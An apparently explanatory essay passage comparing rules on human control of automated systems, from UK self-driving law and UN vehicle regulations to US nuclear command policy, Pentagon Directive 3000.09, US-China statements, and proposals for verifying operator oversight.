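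Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The protection ends when the time allowed for a takeover runs out, so the allowed time must be long enough for the person to prepare. Later rules will set the number of seconds, and the government plans to put the Act fully into effect in 2027. In the United States, state law applies and juries often divide the blame, so a driver who responds too late may not know who is liable until a trial is over.

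### The rules for weapons

In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Biden administration committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. Because the commitment includes termination, it would also cover an abort. But it is a policy that a later president can replace.

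In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. The act doesn't define these actions or set a penalty. Two officers who turn their launch keys would satisfy the requirement, although they know little about the reported attack and are trained to obey any valid order. Their share of responsibility would be close to zero by Douer and Meyer's measure.

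Missile launch officers have little room to refuse an order. In 1973, Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. A crew that could refuse might prevent a mad or mistaken launch, but an enemy might then doubt that the missiles would be launched.

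For other weapons, the main US rule is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions on and off. Unlike nuclear missiles, which lack this kind of automatic abort, these weapons must break off an attack they can't finish within the time and area the commander intended, or get an operator's input before continuing.

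Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some systems that defend bases and ships under human supervision are exempt. The exemption makes sense when many missiles arrive at once, but Patriot's record in 2003 shows that defensive weapons can also kill the wrong people.

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans need to keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in December 2026 in *The AI arms race has a new front*. China said both countries should keep AI "always under human control".

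Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's November 2026 report *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Bessent's version covers far more than nuclear weapons, but being involved is a weaker condition than being in control, because an officer who only switched a weapon on in the morning would still be involved in everything it did that day.

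### Time, information and power to refuse

The rules differ in how much time, information and power to refuse they give the person who is meant to correct the machine.

| Rule | Time | Information | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 (supervised driving) | No minimum | System status and warnings | The driver can override |
| UN Regulation 157 (lane keeping) | Normally at least 10 seconds | System status and a takeover request | The driver can override, unless a collision would be imminent |
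| Global rules, when a person must take over | The car checks that the person is ready | Proposed guidance on continuous information | If the person doesn't take over, the car reaches a safe state |
| Pentagon directive | No minimum | Controls and status that operators can understand | Operators can switch functions off |
| US nuclear policy and statute | No minimum | Not specified | Not specified |
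| US-China statements | No minimum | Not specified | Not specified |

Only the lane-keeping regulation specifies how many seconds a person has to respond, which is possible because the car can do something safe when the time runs out. The nuclear commitments don't cover a president who fails to answer in time, and a president with only thirty seconds to approve a computer's recommendation would still count as "in the loop" under them.

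Some proposals are more specific. Article 36, a British campaign group that promoted the phrase "meaningful human control", wants users to have accurate information about the weapon and its surroundings, time to judge, and a chance to intervene. These conditions are clearer than "appropriate" judgement, but they contain no numbers. Some nuclear proposals are more concrete. Winnefeld's delayed response would give a president hours, and Shanahan's rule would require disclosing which parts of an assessment came from generative AI.

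A military could also test whether its crews really check the machine by planting false targets in exercises and counting how many the crew rejects. If a crew caught all of 300 planted errors, the military could be 95% confident that the crew would miss fewer than 1% of similar ones. The result would be a less reliable guide to a real attack, when the crew would be frightened and would not expect a test.

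Other countries would have trouble checking any of this. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether a person or a program would order a launch. Even the officer in charge of one Patriot battery in 2003 apparently did not realise it was in automatic mode. Governments also have good reasons to keep their command software secret from enemies. A country that kept its promise might therefore be unable to prove it, and might suspect its rival of cheating.

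In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution for autonomous weapons. After each attack, the weapon would store a sealed record of what the operator saw and did. The military would give an international body a hash of the record, a short code that would no longer match the record if anyone altered it. If inspectors later questioned an attack, they could ask for the record and check it against the hash. The military would not have to reveal records that nobody questioned.

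A record like this could show that an operator approved a target half a second after it appeared, too fast for a careful check. It could not show what the operator was thinking, and a government could forge the record before computing the hash. For nuclear weapons, there would be no attack record to inspect until after a launch, and governments are unlikely to share their records of exercises.
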